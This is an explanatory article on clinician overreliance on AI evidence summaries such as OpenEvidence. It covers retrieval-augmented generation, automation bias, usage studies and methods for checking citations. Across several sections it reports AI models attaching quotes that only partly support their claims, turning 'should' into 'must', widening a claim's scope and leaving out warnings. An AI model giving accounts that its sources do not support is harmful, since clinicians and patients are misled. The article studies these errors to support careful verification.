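# Clinician overreliance on AI evidence summaries and the safeguards against it

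## AI evidence tools and how clinicians use them

An AI evidence tool is software that answers a clinician's question with a generated summary of medical literature, usually with citations. Evidence synthesis means combining the findings of several studies or guidelines into one answer to a clinical question, and these tools offer a form of it in seconds for a single patient. Clinicians have adopted them quickly. *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, a Fierce Healthcare article, reports that 39% of the nearly 1,700 physicians in an American Medical Association survey in early 2026 used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from the previous survey. The main worry is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output or failing to check output that needed checking.

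### From question to cited answer

Internists ask these tools about topics such as heart failure regimens, thyroid nodules and drug interactions, according to a joint release by ACP, a professional body for internists, and OpenEvidence, the company behind the most widely used tool in the United States (ACP and OpenEvidence, 2026). In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure is still breathless on enalapril, an ACE inhibitor. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 25, and anything under 30 counts as severe impairment. Her doctor wants to replace the enalapril with sacubitril/valsartan, a newer combination drug, and asks the tool for the starting dose.

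According to the drug's US label, most patients start on 49/51 mg twice a day, but patients with an eGFR under 30 start on 24/26 mg. Patients also must not take the drug within 36 hours of a dose of an ACE inhibitor, because the two together can cause angioedema, a swelling that can close the throat. A good answer would include both the starting doses and the 36-hour restriction.

Most AI evidence tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a tool of this kind. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the companies do not publish their tools' architectures, base models or training methods.

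Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits a library of articles, guidelines and drug labels into short passages, and a model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a doctor asks a question, the software turns it into a vector *q* in the same way and scores each passage vector *d* by the cosine of the angle between the two, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated. Many systems also run a keyword search, because matching by meaning alone can retrieve a passage about a related drug with a different dose.

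The software then keeps the best-scoring passages, often after a second model has re-ranked them, and drops the rest. Suppose it keeps twenty passages and the label's paragraph on kidney impairment ranks twenty-first. The answer will then be based on trial reports and reviews, which mostly discuss patients with better kidney function (PARADIGM-HF, the main trial of this drug, excluded people with an eGFR under 30). The doctor won't see on the screen that the software dropped the label's paragraph.

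The surviving passages go into the language model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model writes the answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to its probability given the prompt and the text so far. The model also learned a good deal of medicine in training, and a dose that comes from training looks the same in the answer as one from a retrieved passage.

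In some systems, the model adds citations while writing the answer. In others, a separate step matches sentences to source passages afterwards. Lotan and colleagues gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and received 4,979 citations, about 33 per answer. An answer can have many citations even if some sources don't support the sentences they are attached to, or the doctor opens none of them.

### Systematic reviews and editor-written references

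Before looking at any results, a team writing a systematic review of the same drug writes a protocol that fixes the question, the databases to search and the rules for including a study. Two people usually screen the search results independently. The team then judges each included study for bias and, where the studies are similar enough, pools their results. In the simplest form of pooling, study *i* has an effect estimate *y*ᵢ with variance *v*ᵢ, and the combined estimate is Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ = 1/*v*ᵢ, so more precise studies count for more. A language model that reads twenty passages has no such explicit weights and may give a small study and a large one a sentence each.

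The review also leaves a record, so a reader can see the search terms, count the excluded studies and repeat the work. Repeating a query to an AI evidence tool is a weaker test because the product may have changed in the meantime. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that found only 11 early evaluations of OpenEvidence, lists the tool's continuous updating among the reasons their results are hard to compare.

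A systematic review often takes a year or more and covers one question, so a doctor who needs an answer this afternoon can't wait for one. Quite possibly nobody has written one for patients with an eGFR of 25. Samuel Finlayson, OpenEvidence's senior vice president of medical AI, made this point about expert appraisal teams in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, and called the company's automated grading of sources a complement to traditional evidence synthesis. That seems a fair description of these tools generally, provided users don't treat them as a replacement for it.

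Until recently the usual compromise was an edited reference, the best known being UpToDate. In its older form, specialists write a page on a topic under their own names, editors and reviewers check it, and they revise it as evidence changes. A doctor prescribing sacubitril/valsartan finds the dosing section of the drug's page and works out which line fits her patient. An AI evidence tool does that last step for her, which accounts for much of its convenience and some of its risk. Mistakes in its answer may also be less likely to be noticed, because she may be the only person who reads it, while thousands of clinicians read the same UpToDate page and some of them know the subject better than she does.

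### Automation bias and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while giving too little weight to contrary information. In the 1990s, psychologists studied it in pilots who trusted cockpit aids over their other instruments. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, but clinicians who are short of time may also accept a wrong answer even if they don't particularly trust the tool.

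Suppose the tool wrongly gives 49/51 mg as the starting dose and the doctor prescribes it. This is a commission error, a mistake made by following wrong advice. The contrary information was easily available, since she had typed in the eGFR herself and could have looked up the label.

Suppose the tool gives the right dose, 24/26 mg, but leaves out the 36-hour gap. The doctor tells her patient to take the last enalapril tonight and the first new tablet in the morning. She has made an omission error, a mistake that happens because the tool left out something important. Omission errors are the harder of the two to catch because she has no false statement to doubt and no citation to check. She would have to already know that a warning was missing or look for one elsewhere.

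Whether a clinician catches either error depends on what they already know about the subject. A heart failure specialist would probably question the 49/51 mg dose. It therefore matters a great deal who uses these tools and whether they ask about subjects they know.

### Who uses OpenEvidence, and for what

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use these tools, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study examined about 271 million queries sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026 by 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Over those thirty months, monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all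 the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the average active user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5, and that the share who came back the following month rose from about 70% to 90%.

OpenEvidence supplied the de-identified data, and three of the study's authors are its employees. The company did not fund the study, which Harvard Medical School describes as federally funded. The journal is also connected to the company, because the JAMA Network licenses content to OpenEvidence, as the French-language site iamedicale.org notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026). These interests would be a serious concern if the study claimed that the answers were accurate, but they matter less for a count of queries. Anyone who wanted to repeat the count would still need the company's logs. If anything, the study's count of physicians is modest. It found 556,200 US physicians on the platform, well below the roughly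 650,000 that Mint reported in May, citing NBC News, perhaps because the researchers counted only users whose details they could verify.

Researchers used a language model to classify clinicians' queries, which numbered 38.8 million according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Among physicians, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of all their queries, and diagnosis made up 13.9%. Nurse practitioners showed a similar pattern, with 34.3% on treatment and 17.3% on diagnosis. The treatment questions covered choosing a drug, adjusting its dose, checking its safety and handling complications.

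Published evaluations of these tools deal mostly with diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, as iamedicale.org observes, and the tools' reliability in choosing a treatment or dose remains largely unknown. Feng et al. (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, also criticize the reliance on hypothetical and exam-style questions. They based their evaluation on 620 real queries that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence. The 33.1% and 13.9% figures are a reason for caution in applying experiments on AI diagnosis to how clinicians use literature summaries.

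Younger clinicians use the platform most. Those with fewer than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, against 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. Physicians within a decade of medical school sent 61.8% of all physician queries, and residents and fellows sent 27.2%. (The groups must overlap, because these shares and the 16.5% from the most senior physicians add up to more than 100%.) Recent graduates accounted for 2.54 times as much use as their numbers among working physicians would predict, and residents and fellows for 1.84 times as much. Usage data cannot show whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that builds clinical reasoning, a question raised in the editorial that *JAMA* ran with the study.

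Many questions also fall outside the clinician's own specialty. The share ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians, with surgeons at about 70% and anaesthetists at 73%. The figure for emergency physicians may be too high, because they routinely treat heart attacks and overdoses, and a classifier could count questions about these as cardiology or toxicology. Misclassification is a less likely explanation for the surgeons' figure. Within their specialty, physicians mostly searched for studies and guidelines. Outside it, they wanted basic information about diseases and drugs, as people do when they don't know a subject well.

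Iamedicale.org concludes that clinicians often consult the tool where they are least able to check its answers, and that this raises the risk of automation bias. The inference is reasonable, but the study did not record wrong answers or harm to patients. The same numbers could also reflect good practice, since a surgeon who looks up an unfamiliar drug might otherwise have guessed.

### The competing tools and who pays for them

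OpenEvidence is free to clinicians, who sign up with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. Makers of drugs and medical devices pay for it through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The company expects between $400 million and $500 million from advertisers this year, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, has promised that the core product will stay free. The Avvenire article acknowledges that nobody accuses the advertisers of choosing treatments, but argues that a tool's source of income eventually shapes its priorities. This is only a suspicion, but a hospital would want to settle it before recommending the tool.

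UpToDate uses the older business model, in which its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, sells subscriptions to hospitals and individual clinicians. It has added a chatbot, UpToDate Expert AI. The Miami Herald names several other rivals. Doximity, an online network for physicians that earns most of its revenue from drug companies and health systems, offers its own assistant, DoxGPT, and has bought a start-up that summarises medical literature. Abridge, which sells software that writes up patient visits, is adding decision support. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026 and gives it to US providers free. Fitt Insider's *Clinical AI Hits a Tipping Point* (2026) describes this as a way to win users early. The publisher Elsevier also sells a clinical AI product to institutions.

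Figures on which tool doctors prefer tend to come from the vendors. Doximity (2026) published side-by-side comparisons in which physicians picked DoxGPT's answer 61% of the time and OpenEvidence's 26%. Their reasons included the absence of full-screen banner advertisements. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) cited a trial by researchers at Stanford and Harvard in which some physicians could consult any resource. Those physicians used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8%. Both sets of figures provide little evidence about which tool is safer to rely on.

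Hospitals have less control over safeguards when a tool is free, because staff can start using it on their own. A hospital that buys a subscription can negotiate over what its staff see and train them before switching the tool on. According to Avvenire, NYU Langone, a large New York health system, formally integrated OpenEvidence only after its clinicians were already using it on their own. In Spain, the head of internal medicine at a Madrid hospital told El Español (*La principal IA de ayuda clínica se apaga en la UE*, 2026) that hospitals there paid for no tools of this type, and that the most they had done was allow access through the firewall.

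### The withdrawal from the EU and the UK

OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in late April 2026, which is why the Madrid doctor spoke of using it in the past tense. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* traces the news to a report of 28 April. The company attributed the withdrawal to "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and named the EU Artificial Intelligence Act among the rules concerned, according to a notice quoted by Vera Health, a competitor offering itself as a replacement. El Español describes a gastroenterologist who was about to demonstrate OpenEvidence to a class of doctors when he found the notice instead of the search box.

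The Act classes a system like this as high-risk, which brings duties on documentation, risk management and human oversight. The company says it cannot realistically meet them, according to ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie*. Those duties had not yet taken effect when the company left, and on 7 May, little more than a week later, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move some of them from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act does not cover the UK, so the uncertainty the notice mentions there must have another cause, which the company did not specify.

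A later Reuters story from September 2026, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic, OpenEvidence partner to bring medical AI worldwide*, describes the platform as free to clinicians in the United States and Europe. In November, however, Avvenire still listed the EU and the UK among the places OpenEvidence had left. "Europe" in the Reuters story may refer to countries outside the EU and the UK, such as Switzerland, or the description may be out of date.

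## Checking an AI summary against its sources

A doctor checking a sentence in an AI summary needs to establish five things: whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether it covers this patient and dose, how strong the study is, and what contrary or newer evidence the answer leaves out. This order saves time because a doctor who finds that the source doesn't exist can skip the other questions about it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, divides the task in much the same way and notes that a list of citations often establishes only whether the sources exist.

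### Whether the source exists

A language model that generates references without retrieving sources can cite a paper that doesn't exist. The reference looks like any other, with plausible authors, a real journal and a believable year. The doctor discovers the error only by opening the link, which is dead or leads to a different paper. Comparing the linked paper's title, first author and year with the reference takes a few seconds.

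A bad link doesn't prove that the claim is false. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, sorted citations into four kinds. In one kind, the link opened a different source from the one named, but that source did contain the information.

Tools that retrieve documents before writing seem to invent references rarely. Lotan and colleagues examined 4,979 OpenEvidence citations, confirmed none as fabricated, and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the citations were independent, finding none in 4,979 would put the true fabrication rate below about 0.06% with 95% confidence (the "rule of three", 3/*n*). The upper limit is higher because the citations came from only 150 prompts, but a doctor using this tool can still reasonably spend little time checking that its references exist. Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the sources supported the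 tool's claims.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

When a citation doesn't support a sentence in the summary, the link works and the paper is on the right topic, but some detail in the sentence isn't in the paper. The quickest test is to search the paper for the most specific thing in the sentence, such as a number, a date or the word "must".

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced an automated version of this test called SourceCheckup. A language model splits an answer into separate medical facts, and a model then marks each one "found" or "not found" in the cited page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who ran a stricter test on newer models in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), report that the published study found half or more of the responses were not fully supported.

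Zhang and colleagues built a question-answering system on four American guidelines covering heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave fourteen models 222 synthetic questions and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software checked that each quote appeared in the guideline, and a language model then judged whether the quote alone supported every point in the claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases each and agreed closely with the judging model's verdicts, with Cohen's kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance).

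| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quote fully supports | Claims supported after searching everything the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
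| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the shortfalls were unsupported additions, where the quote supports only part of the claim and the model added the rest. These made up 347 of claude-opus-5's 401 shortfalls. Another 40 were strength inflation, as when "should" in a guideline becomes "must" in the answer. A few were causal upgrades, where the source reports that two things occur together and the answer states that one causes the other. Outright contradictions were very rare.

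An unsupported addition may still be true. One model listed high-intensity statins with their doses and wrote that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The guideline quote it attached included neither the doses nor the percentage, though both are standard figures. The last column of the table shows that, for the larger models, most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guideline sections they had read. A doctor who finds that a quote doesn't fully support a claim should therefore read the text around the quote before rejecting the claim.

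These results probably make the models look better than they are, because the researchers had a language model write the questions from the guidelines to ensure that the guidelines contained the answers. The passages retrieved for a doctor's real question may not contain an answer. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* lists interpretive errors despite accurate citations as one of OpenEvidence's limitations.

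### Patient group, dose and outcome

A source can support a sentence in the summary and still not apply to the patient. Zhang and colleagues call one form of this "scope inflation", such as when advice for people with diabetes becomes advice for everyone. The usual sign is a sentence that specifies no population, or only a very broad one such as "patients with heart failure". For the woman in the heart failure example, a tool could correctly cite PARADIGM-HF for the benefits of sacubitril/valsartan, but the doctor would have to read the trial's exclusion criteria to learn that it left out patients like her.

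The doctor should also check the dose and the outcome against the source. Trials often raise the dose gradually towards a target that some patients never reach. "Improves outcomes" might refer to deaths, hospital admissions or a blood test, and a drug that improves a blood test may not help patients live longer. If the summary doesn't name an outcome, the doctor should look for the trial's primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance as their main measure.

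Zhang and colleagues counted few cases of scope inflation, between 3 and 12 per model. But their sources were guidelines, which usually name the patients each recommendation is for. Trial reports describe their patients in a methods section that a retrieved passage may not include, so I expect scope inflation to be more common in summaries of them.

How well an AI summary fits local practice also depends on the country. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standard searches on ten common conditions and made 80 evaluations of OpenEvidence's answers. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the US-based searches matched management guidelines better than the others. The study was small and exploratory, and its authors did the rating themselves. Still, a doctor in Kenya or Oman has reason to check whether a recommended drug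 or test is available locally and whether national guidance agrees.

### The strength of the study

AI summaries tend to describe the findings of a large randomised trial and a study of forty patients in the same way ("X reduces Y"), each with just a citation number. A firm statement that doesn't mention the kind of study supporting it is a sign of overconfidence. The cited paper's abstract will usually give the study design, the number of patients and the confidence interval.

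Weak evidence is normal in medicine. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* collected 13,440 ratings from Cochrane reviews, which use a standard system called GRADE to rate how trustworthy a body of evidence is. Only 14% of the ratings were high and 32% were moderate. The other 54% were low or very low, most often because of a risk of bias or because the studies were too small to give a precise answer. Cochrane's questions are not a sample of what doctors ask, but a tool whose answers all sound certain is very likely overstating many of them. Some tools now attach an automatic grade to their sources.

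Several citations may also come from one trial, since large trials produce a main paper, subgroup papers and follow-up reports. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models used to verify medical claims give such papers too much credit. If someone pools one trial with variance *v* as though it were *n* separate trials, the inverse-variance formula gives a combined variance of *v*/*n*, and the confidence interval shrinks by a factor of √*n*. Four papers from one trial would therefore make the result look twice as precise with no additional patients. Clinicians can identify the duplication by a shared trial name or registration number in the abstracts.

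### Missing and newer evidence

The last step, checking for omitted studies, is the hardest because an omission leaves almost no trace in the summary. A doctor can look for indirect signs, such as a newest citation that is several years old or sources that all agree on a subject she knows to be contested. Otherwise she has to search again, either by checking the current guideline or by asking the tool which recent studies contradict its answer.

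Retrieval can miss such evidence, as the use of stents for stable angina shows. Stable angina is chest pain on exertion, caused by a narrowed coronary artery that lets too little blood through. For years cardiologists opened these arteries with stents, small mesh tubes, partly because they believed this prevented heart attacks and deaths. The COURAGE trial (2007) randomly assigned 2,287 patients to drugs alone or drugs plus a procedure to open the artery, nearly always with a stent. After a median of 4.6 years, about 19.0% of the stent group and 18.5% of the drug group had died or had a heart attack. ISCHEMIA (2020), with 5,179 patients, found no significant difference in its main outcome either. Doctors still use stents to relieve angina, but the case for using them to prevent heart attacks and deaths in such patients is now weak.

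In *Behind the Magic*, an essay in Sensible Medicine, the student Alex Knapp asks how an AI tool would have answered the question of whether stenting prevents heart attacks soon after the COURAGE trial. A tool that retrieves passages by text similarity scores them on whether they are about stents and angina. The score doesn't reflect a passage's date, the quality of the study or whether a later trial has overturned its findings. "Stenting prevents heart attacks" and "stenting does not prevent heart attacks" share nearly all their words and can get very similar vectors. The result then depends heavily on how many passages support each claim.

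Suppose the library holds 200 passages that favour stenting and 10 that report the contrary trial, all equally similar to the question, and the software picks 20 at random. On average it picks about one contrary passage, but about 36% of the time it picks none, and the model writes its answer from 20 passages that all favour the older practice. The numbers are invented and real similarity scores are never all equal, but the bias doesn't depend on these details, because a new trial starts out with a handful of papers against decades of earlier ones.

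Retrieving both sides doesn't fully solve the problem. Knapp cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which the accuracy of RAG systems fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents contradicted each other. She proposes giving more weight to recent papers and stronger study designs. Commercial tools may already do this. When one reader of the essay asked OpenEvidence about it, the reply described a system that weighs study design and recency and points out disagreements, but a language model's account of its own workings is weak evidence.

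The essay contains no test of any product. A doctor who asks about stable angina today would probably get a good answer, because guidelines have long reflected both trials. The danger is greatest in the first few years after a reversal, and reversals are fairly common. Knapp cites an analysis by Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu of one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which about 13% of the articles making claims about medical practice overturned an accepted practice.

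### One claim checked from start to finish

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, claude-opus-5 recommended talking to a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from week 12 of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnant women. The recommendation came with a quote that patients "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" for this purpose.

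The source exists, and the software had confirmed the quote's wording. The quote supports the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week starting point. That added detail is still sound, since the US Preventive Services Task Force also advises starting after 12 weeks in women at high risk.

The patient group is more of a problem because the quote begins at "should be counseled", after the words naming the patients. The quote appears to come from the blood pressure guideline, so it presumably concerns women with high blood pressure. If this patient has diabetes, the dose is also questionable. Recent editions of the American Diabetes Association's standards, another of the four documents in the test, recommend 100 to 150 mg a day for pregnant women with type 1 or type 2 diabetes.

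Randomised trials support aspirin for this use. In ASPRE (2017), one of the best known, women at high risk were given 150 mg a day or a placebo, starting at 11 to 14 weeks. Preeclampsia that led to delivery before 37 weeks occurred in 1.6% of the aspirin group and 4.3% of the placebo group. The trial is good evidence for aspirin but provides little evidence about 81 mg. A search for contrary evidence would turn up the same disagreement about dose. The doctor can therefore accept the advice to use aspirin and the starting week, but she still has to decide on the dose if her patient has diabetes.

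### Tests of whole answers

Claim-by-claim checking can't show how often a tool's advice as a whole would hurt someone. The largest attempt to measure this is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes tests from April to June 2026. The researchers took 100 cases from written consultations in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the answer. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated a long list of possible actions for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

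The researchers tested 45 language models and four clinical RAG systems, focusing on 20 recent models and the clinical systems. Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The clinical systems had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them.

Errors can be serious, as in the case of a woman with advanced melanoma who wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and bringing in her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with extra medication beforehand and a slower infusion.

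However, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who follows every link and confirms every sentence will catch none of them, because finding an omission requires searching for missing evidence. The figure may be somewhat inflated, since the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate citations.

The clinical systems may also perform less well for doctors than they did in the main tests, which used direct software connections to the products. When the researchers typed in a subset of cases by hand, the scores were lower wherever they had both scores to compare, although the two rounds took place at somewhat different times.

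The same paper reports a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They did better with GPT-5.4, or with any resource they liked, than with conventional resources alone. But they left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations, and would have scored higher had they included them all. Doctors can therefore misuse these tools by ignoring good advice as well as by relying on them too much, and a safeguard that makes doctors more suspicious of everything could lead them to ignore more good advice.

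OpenEvidence did reasonably well in a test of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 960 prompts built from 30 clinical scenarios. Its recommendation was correct in 71.3% of the clear-cut cases where it made one. It underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in an earlier study with the same benchmark. It also recommended a higher level of care than needed for 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home.

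When the triage prompts included objective clinical data as well as symptoms, missed emergencies fell from 25% to zero. This result probably carries over to summarising literature, although the two tasks are very different. Typing in the vital signs and test results takes seconds and may prevent more errors than checking the answer afterwards.

### Clinical tools against general models

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that general AI models beat clinical tools in a study that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. The researchers compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, where three AI models judged the answers. They also did better on 100 questions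 based on real physician queries, where three physicians from a pool of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest because the researchers had asked for access to its software for an in-house tool and been refused. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. The scientific objection, which is more useful to a reader, is that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions and answers in training, as the journal's own reviewers pointed out. That makes the 100 real questions the better evidence. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, two outside experts interviewed by Spichak, also found them the most compelling part of the study, but the researchers published only a sample of them.

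Feng et al. got the opposite result about two weeks later. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and the version of OpenEvidence available on 15 June 2026. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. Length may explain some of GPT-5.5's deficit, because its answers were usually the shorter of the two and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

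OpenEvidence ran the survey and collected the data, although the authors have no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. The median rating took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to open a source. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality (38.8 points), but the physicians in the main analysis saw only the answers' text, without citations, so they must have judged the sources largely by how the text described them. Physicians who rated the same pair barely agreed beyond chance on which answer was easier to verify.

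The two studies used different questions, raters and model versions, so neither refutes the other. Wu and colleagues, who used fixed ratings of actions rather than preferences between answers, also found that clinical tools did better than the best general models. This slightly favours the clinical tools, at least for advice on managing a patient. TechTarget describes a later OpenEvidence model that outscored Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on NOHARM and other benchmarks, but those scores come from the company itself. None of these comparisons checked whether the citations supported each claim, so a hospital choosing a tool would benefit from running that test on a few dozen of its own questions.

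### What checking costs, and when to do it

The average active OpenEvidence user sends about 40 queries a month. If the five steps take 5 minutes for one important claim, checking one such claim per answer would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes a month. Checking every citation is impractical because, at 33 citations per answer, it would take 2 hours and 45 minutes for a single query.

Most of that time would go to checks that find no serious error. If a share *p* of answers contain a serious error and a check catches a share *c* of those errors, a doctor needs on average 1/(*pc*) checks to catch one. If *p* is 3%, close to the lowest severe-error rate in NOHARM, and *c* is one half, she needs about 67 checks, which take five and a half hours. If *p* is 15% instead, she needs about 13 checks, which take a little over an hour. The value of *c* is a guess, and it could be much lower for omissions.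 Even so, doctors would probably do better to check selectively, where errors are more likely or would do more harm.

The full check makes sense when the answer would change what the doctor does and a mistake would be hard to undo, as with prescribing a drug in pregnancy or stopping a blood thinner. It also makes sense when the patient differs from most trial participants, for example because she is very old or has failing kidneys. New drugs and recently overturned findings also call for it, since the AI tool may not yet retrieve the latest evidence. Doctors should also check more when working outside their specialty.

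A clinician who uses a summary to remind herself of something she already knows well only has to glance at the source, and if she asked out of curiosity, she may not have to check it at all. For doses, she can check the drug label, which is usually quicker to read than the summary's citations. In the heart failure example, a few minutes with the label would have prevented both errors.

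## How clinicians come to rely on AI summaries

Experiments have repeatedly shown that clinicians follow wrong advice from software, but they provide much less evidence about why. For AI summaries there are six plausible causes. Checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it, long runs of correct answers build trust, and fluent writing can be mistaken for competence. Clinicians are also short of time, ask about subjects outside their specialty, and tend to check only the answers that surprise them. The evidence is strongest for lack of expertise and weakest for fluent writing and time pressure. Several of the main experiments used X-rays or simple labels and involved no language model.

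### Checking costs more than accepting

Accepting an AI summary's answer takes no time, while fully checking one important claim might take a doctor five minutes. She loses that time immediately and usually gains nothing, because the answer was right. If she skips the check and the answer is wrong, the patient suffers the harm, perhaps weeks later, and nobody may ever connect it with the summary.

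Speed is also the reason many doctors use these tools. Paul Sax of Brigham and Women's Hospital told NBC News that searching with OpenEvidence is "frictionless", according to Mint, and many of the clinicians interviewed said it saved them significant time compared with references such as UpToDate. Checking every answer would take up most of the time saved.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, offers some support for this explanation. It reports that users are more likely to defer to software when its output is harder to check independently. This is only a correlation, and answers that are hard to check may come from harder questions, where doctors would be tempted to defer anyway.

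Errors also get through when checking requires little more than careful reading. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Most missed significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. This study is more relevant to AI summaries than most because the physicians were reviewing generated text. But it didn't compare drafts that were easy to check with drafts that were hard to check, so it can't show that effort was the reason.

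### Long runs of correct answers

A doctor learns how far to trust a tool partly from her own experience with it, but she sees few errors to learn from if the tool is mostly accurate. Suppose she sends 40 queries a month, about the average for an active OpenEvidence user, and 2% of the answers are wrong (an assumption chosen to favour the tool). She will get 0.8 wrong answers a month on average, and none in about 45% of months (0.98⁴⁰). Even if she checked every answer perfectly, she would need about 150 answers, nearly four months' worth, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

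Suppose a clinician receives 480 AI answers a year, 2% of them are wrong, and she notices one error in four. On average, she will receive 9.6 wrong answers a year. She will notice 2.4 of these, or one every five months, and count the other 7.2 as correct.

A simple Bayesian model shows how this affects her beliefs. Suppose she starts out sceptical, expecting one answer in ten to be wrong, and holds that belief about as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, one of them wrong. After a year, her estimate of the error rate will be (1 + 2.4) / (10 + 480), or 0.7%. If she had noticed every error, it would be (1 + 9.6) / (10 + 480), or 2.2%. Using the tool for longer won't correct the mistake, because her estimate will settle at 0.5%, the rate at which she notices errors.

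Wu and colleagues similarly write that high accuracy can increase the risk of doctors accepting errors without detecting them, but they did not test this. There are also anecdotes of growing trust. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who calls himself an AI sceptic, first used OpenEvidence mainly to look up facts and now regards it as "a thought partner", according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. His trust may be justified, and nothing in the article suggests that he has stopped checking its answers.

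Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the idea. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, and no language model was involved. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

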